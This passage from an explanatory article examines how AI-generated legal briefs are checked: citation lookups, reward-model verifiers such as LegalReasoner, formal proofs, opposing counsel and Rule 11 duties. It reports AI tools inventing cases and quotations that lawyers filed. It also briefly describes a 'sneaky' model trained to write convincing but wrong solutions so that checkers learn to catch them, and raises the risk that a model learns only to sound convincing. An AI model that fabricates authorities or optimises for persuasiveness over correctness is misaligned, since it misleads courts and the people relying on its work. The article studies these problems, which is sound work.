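| Omitted adverse authority | The buyer's brief never mentions the Federal Labour Court's decision. | no | a separate search, opposing counsel |
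| False fact | A witness gives the wrong evening. | no, unless it contradicts another stated fact | documents, cross-examination |

Legal Reader also reports that LawDistrict, a company that sells legal forms, analysed 3,609 documented errors. Invented cases made up 53%, misrepresented real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. A proof would have caught almost none of these, because what a brief says about a case enters the proof as a premise. The figures don't show how often generated briefs miss an exception or draw an unsupported inference, because they come from filings in which somebody noticed an AI error, and an invented case is easy to recognise once someone looks it up.

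A proof can still be useful after somebody finds a bad citation. The user deletes the premise that came from it and runs the solver again. If the conclusion still follows, the brief doesn't need the citation. Some lawyers win despite invented material because they were right on the merits, Charlotin told the news agency AFP in a report carried by The Straits Times. At present a judge has to work out by hand which parts of such a brief still hold without the invented material.

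### Looking up the citations

If LawDistrict's breakdown is typical, software that looks up every cited case and compares every quotation with the original could catch up to 73% of the recorded errors without any formal logic. Charlotin has built a reference checker of this kind, PelAIkan.

Software that checks whether a cited case exists has to find the decision itself, because real documents can mention invented cases. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the case that first made the problem widely known, two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court challenged them, they filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge's order fining the lawyers and their firm $5,000 names the invented cases, so a text search for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, can find a genuine court document.

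Misrepresented cases are harder to catch, and fixing a false quotation can create one. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware sanctions decision of 13 November 2026, in which a lawyer had removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief. A text comparison could have flagged the quotations, but it has nothing to compare once the marks are gone. If lawyers revise their briefs until the software flags nothing, some errors will remain in a form it cannot check. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports a similar concern that the risks of using AI in litigation now extend beyond invented material.

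Every revision also needs a new check. Masnick, who writes for the blog Techdirt, describes lawyers for an American campaign group who filed a brief with invented cases, then filed a corrected version that contained more of them.

Citations of overruled decisions seem rare. Blaze News's July tally has about 1,500 invented cases, but only a little over 30 instances of outdated advice and 15 of repealed laws. Citations of overruled decisions may also be harder to notice than invented ones, because the decision is real and once supported what the brief claims.

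### Models that grade legal reasoning

A lookup cannot determine whether a paraphrase is fair or an inference is reasonable, so researchers have trained language models to score legal reasoning. People call these models verifiers or reward models, but their scores are estimates, not proofs.

In best-of-*N*, one model writes *N* answers and the verifier picks the one with the highest score. In tree search, the verifier scores unfinished answers, and the model continues from the most promising ones. *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (Romano, Schwarz and Giofrè, 2025) tested both methods with seven reward models as verifiers on five sets of multiple-choice legal questions, keeping *N* low, as a user with a limited budget would. It examined how a verifier's usefulness depends on its size, its legal specialisation and whether it was trained on scores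 for each step or only for the final answer.

How often a system gives the right answer depends heavily on its verifier. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt. Four attempts will include at least one correct answer 97% of the time, but a verifier that chooses among them at random will still be right only 60% of the time. The verifier's effect is easy to measure on multiple-choice questions because they have an answer key, which a brief lacks.

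*LegalReasoner* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists the points in dispute, then reasons step by step towards a judgment. A verifier flags any step that scores below 0.5. Another component classifies the error as one of eight types and tries to correct it with a remedy designed for that type. If the model misapplied a legal principle, for example, the system retrieves the relevant provisions and cases. If it miscalculated compensation, a short program redoes the calculation.

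Shi and colleagues used 58,130 Hong Kong cases and a larger set of Chinese criminal cases, keeping 40% of each set for testing. The table shows how often each system correctly predicted whether the court would accept the claim.

| System | Hong Kong cases | Chinese criminal cases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained on the judgments | 72.4% | 68.2% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 77.2% | 72.0% |
| LegalReasoner without verification and correction | 74.5% | 71.0% |
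| Best of ten answers, chosen by a legal verifier | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| LegalReasoner | 80.3% | 77.0% |

Verification and correction together added about six percentage points on both sets. Repairing steps also worked better than writing ten answers and choosing one. On the Hong Kong cases, using a general-purpose verifier to choose the answer gave only 74% to 75%, about the same as using no verifier.

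These figures measure how well the system predicts judgments, which is a different task from checking a brief. Shi and colleagues labeled each step in the training data with the lowest of three scores. One of these, "potential", was the share of possible continuations that reached the court's actual decision, so a valid step in the losing side's argument could count as an error. A proof checker has the opposite weakness, because it accepts a valid step even when the premises are false.

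The cases were also easier than the ones a lawyer faces before a court has ruled. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 use the court's reasoning and judgment to expand the descriptions of the facts, so that they contained enough information to reach the court's result. GPT-4 and legal experts then checked that the descriptions did not give the result away, but because GPT-4 had been given the judgment, it could still have selected the facts that turned out to matter.

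The verifier agreed with human labels on 85.7% of 160 steps, compared with 83.5% for GPT-4. The difference is three or four steps, and the 160 steps came from the data used to train the verifier. At 85.7%, the verifier would misjudge about six steps in a 40-step brief. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic training labels contain errors and that the system may not work as well in other jurisdictions.

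### Arguments written for a weaker checker

Another approach is to train a model to write arguments that are easier to check. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI rewarded a strong model for writing correct solutions to school mathematics problems that a smaller model found convincing. They also trained a "sneaky" version to write convincing but wrong solutions, so that the smaller model would learn to detect them. People working under time limits then got better at judging the strong model's solutions. This training could help lawyers, who often must review a brief quickly, but no published experiment seems to have applied it to legal arguments. It would need many legal questions with reliable answers, since otherwise the strong model might only learn to sound convincing.

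Madeleine Pelli proposes a different use of provers in a paper in the *Local Proceedings of the 20th International Workshop on Juris-Informatics* (JURISIN, 2026). One model would plan a legal argument in ordinary language, another would write a formal proof of each step, and a checker would send back the steps that failed.

Pelli's experiment did not test this design, because no program checked a proof. Pelli gave DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to prove mathematical theorems in Lean, questions from LegalBench and asked only for the final answers. In Pelli's summary, the prover outscored GPT-4 in all four categories it attempted, for example by 80.9% to 75.2% on interpretation. But in the detailed results, GPT-4 scored higher on 25 of 30 tasks, and still on 21 when the prover saw three examples first. Pelli acknowledges that the experiment has not demonstrated formal verification of legal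 reasoning and lacks a more modern model for comparison.

### Opponents and other human reviewers

Of the errors in the table, weak analogies, misleading paraphrases, omitted authorities and false facts are especially hard for software to catch. The opposing side has a strong incentive to find them. In the past year, US courts have also admonished lawyers for failing to report invented citations in their opponents' filings. In at least two cases, judges refused to award fees or grant relief to lawyers who had not reported them.

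This kind of review requires a capable opponent. A person without a lawyer may be unable to check the other side's authorities, and a memorandum written for a client has no opposing side. Firms can ask a colleague to argue against the memorandum before it goes out. They can also give a language model that role, as L4L does with its prosecution and defence agents, although two copies of the same model may overlook the same things.

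The sanctions decisions offer only limited evidence about how well people review briefs. In the Louisiana case, a clerk caught some invented quotations and the judge caught seven more, while the lawyer who filed the brief had not reviewed it. But Charlotin's database contains only errors that somebody found, so researchers cannot use it to estimate how many errors reviewers miss. To measure that, they could plant known errors of each type in briefs and have lawyers review the briefs with and without a proof.

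### The dispute over partial checking

Advocates of partial checking argue that it removes preventable errors and shows a reviewer where the author used judgement. Pelli expects even partial formalisation to improve reliability by "shrinking the space where black-box hallucinations can hide". Sceptics argue that a proof certifies the easy part of a brief and makes the rest seem verified too.

The table partly supports the advocates on preventable errors. Good rules for counting days would prevent miscalculated deadlines, and a solver can compare statements hundreds of pages apart. But the errors that courts most often record can be prevented more cheaply by looking up citations in a database, so a firm should do that before it buys a theorem prover.

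The claim about judgement holds up well for anything that appears in the brief. Invented cases, misquotations and false facts all enter the proof as premises, so a program can list them and assign each a suitable check, such as looking up a citation in a court database or comparing a date with a source document. The list will not include an authority that the brief omits, so these checks will miss the omission.

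A proof can catch unsupported inferences, which are easy to miss because readers supply the missing premise without noticing. The sceptics are right that it also catches easier errors, such as a miscount of the days in a month, which a careful lawyer could find without it.

Their worry about authority is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), the way people use AI products still encourages them to assume that polished answers are correct. It also cites a March 2026 study in which service workers failed to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Neither finding concerns proofs, and in the German experiment on robo-advisers, a "formally verified" label did not significantly increase trust.

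Whether a proof reduces the errors left in a brief depends partly on how carefully a lawyer reviews it afterwards. Suppose a brief contains ten errors, and a lawyer reviewing it alone finds seven and misses three. If a proof catches four of the ten, the lawyer has to look for only the other six, and at the same rate misses about two. If the lawyer reviews less carefully because the brief has passed a formal check, the benefit shrinks. It disappears if the lawyer finds only half of the remaining six, since three errors are then missed, as before.

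If the proof catches only one of the ten errors, the lawyer has much less room to relax, because they will miss more than three of the remaining nine if their catch rate falls below 67%. Partial checking is therefore likely to help with a tax memorandum full of calculations, but it is risky for a brief that consists mostly of case law. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but one missed deadline can lose a case that would have survived several misquotations.

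### Who is responsible for the brief?

In the United States, the person who signs a brief is responsible for what it says. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who presents a document to a federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims, and that evidence supports the factual claims or is likely to. The rule also applies to people without a lawyer, and a law firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations. The American Bar Association's model rules also forbid lawyers from making false statements of law or fact to a court.

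Some courts have added rules aimed at invented citations. According to UNC Law Library, Florida's amended court rules require filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Judge Edwards wrote in the Louisiana case that "ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse".

The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior prosecutor in England who cited an imaginary precedent. The newspaper understood that the citation came from an AI answer to an internet search. Two High Court judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". By late October, the barrister Matthew Lee's tracker had recorded 100 suspected and confirmed British cases of AI hallucination (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

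None of these rules mentions formal proofs, and in the decisions described here, no court gave weight to one. It is unclear whether a party has asked a court to do so. In a sanctions dispute, a proof could still be evidence that the lawyer made a reasonable inquiry. The American Bar Association's 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI partly supports this, since under it the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task.

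If a lawyer used well-tested rules to calculate a deadline and the date turned out to be wrong, they could reasonably point to the proof in their defence. The proof would not excuse citing a judgment that does not exist, because Rule 11 requires lawyers to inquire into the law as well as the logic.
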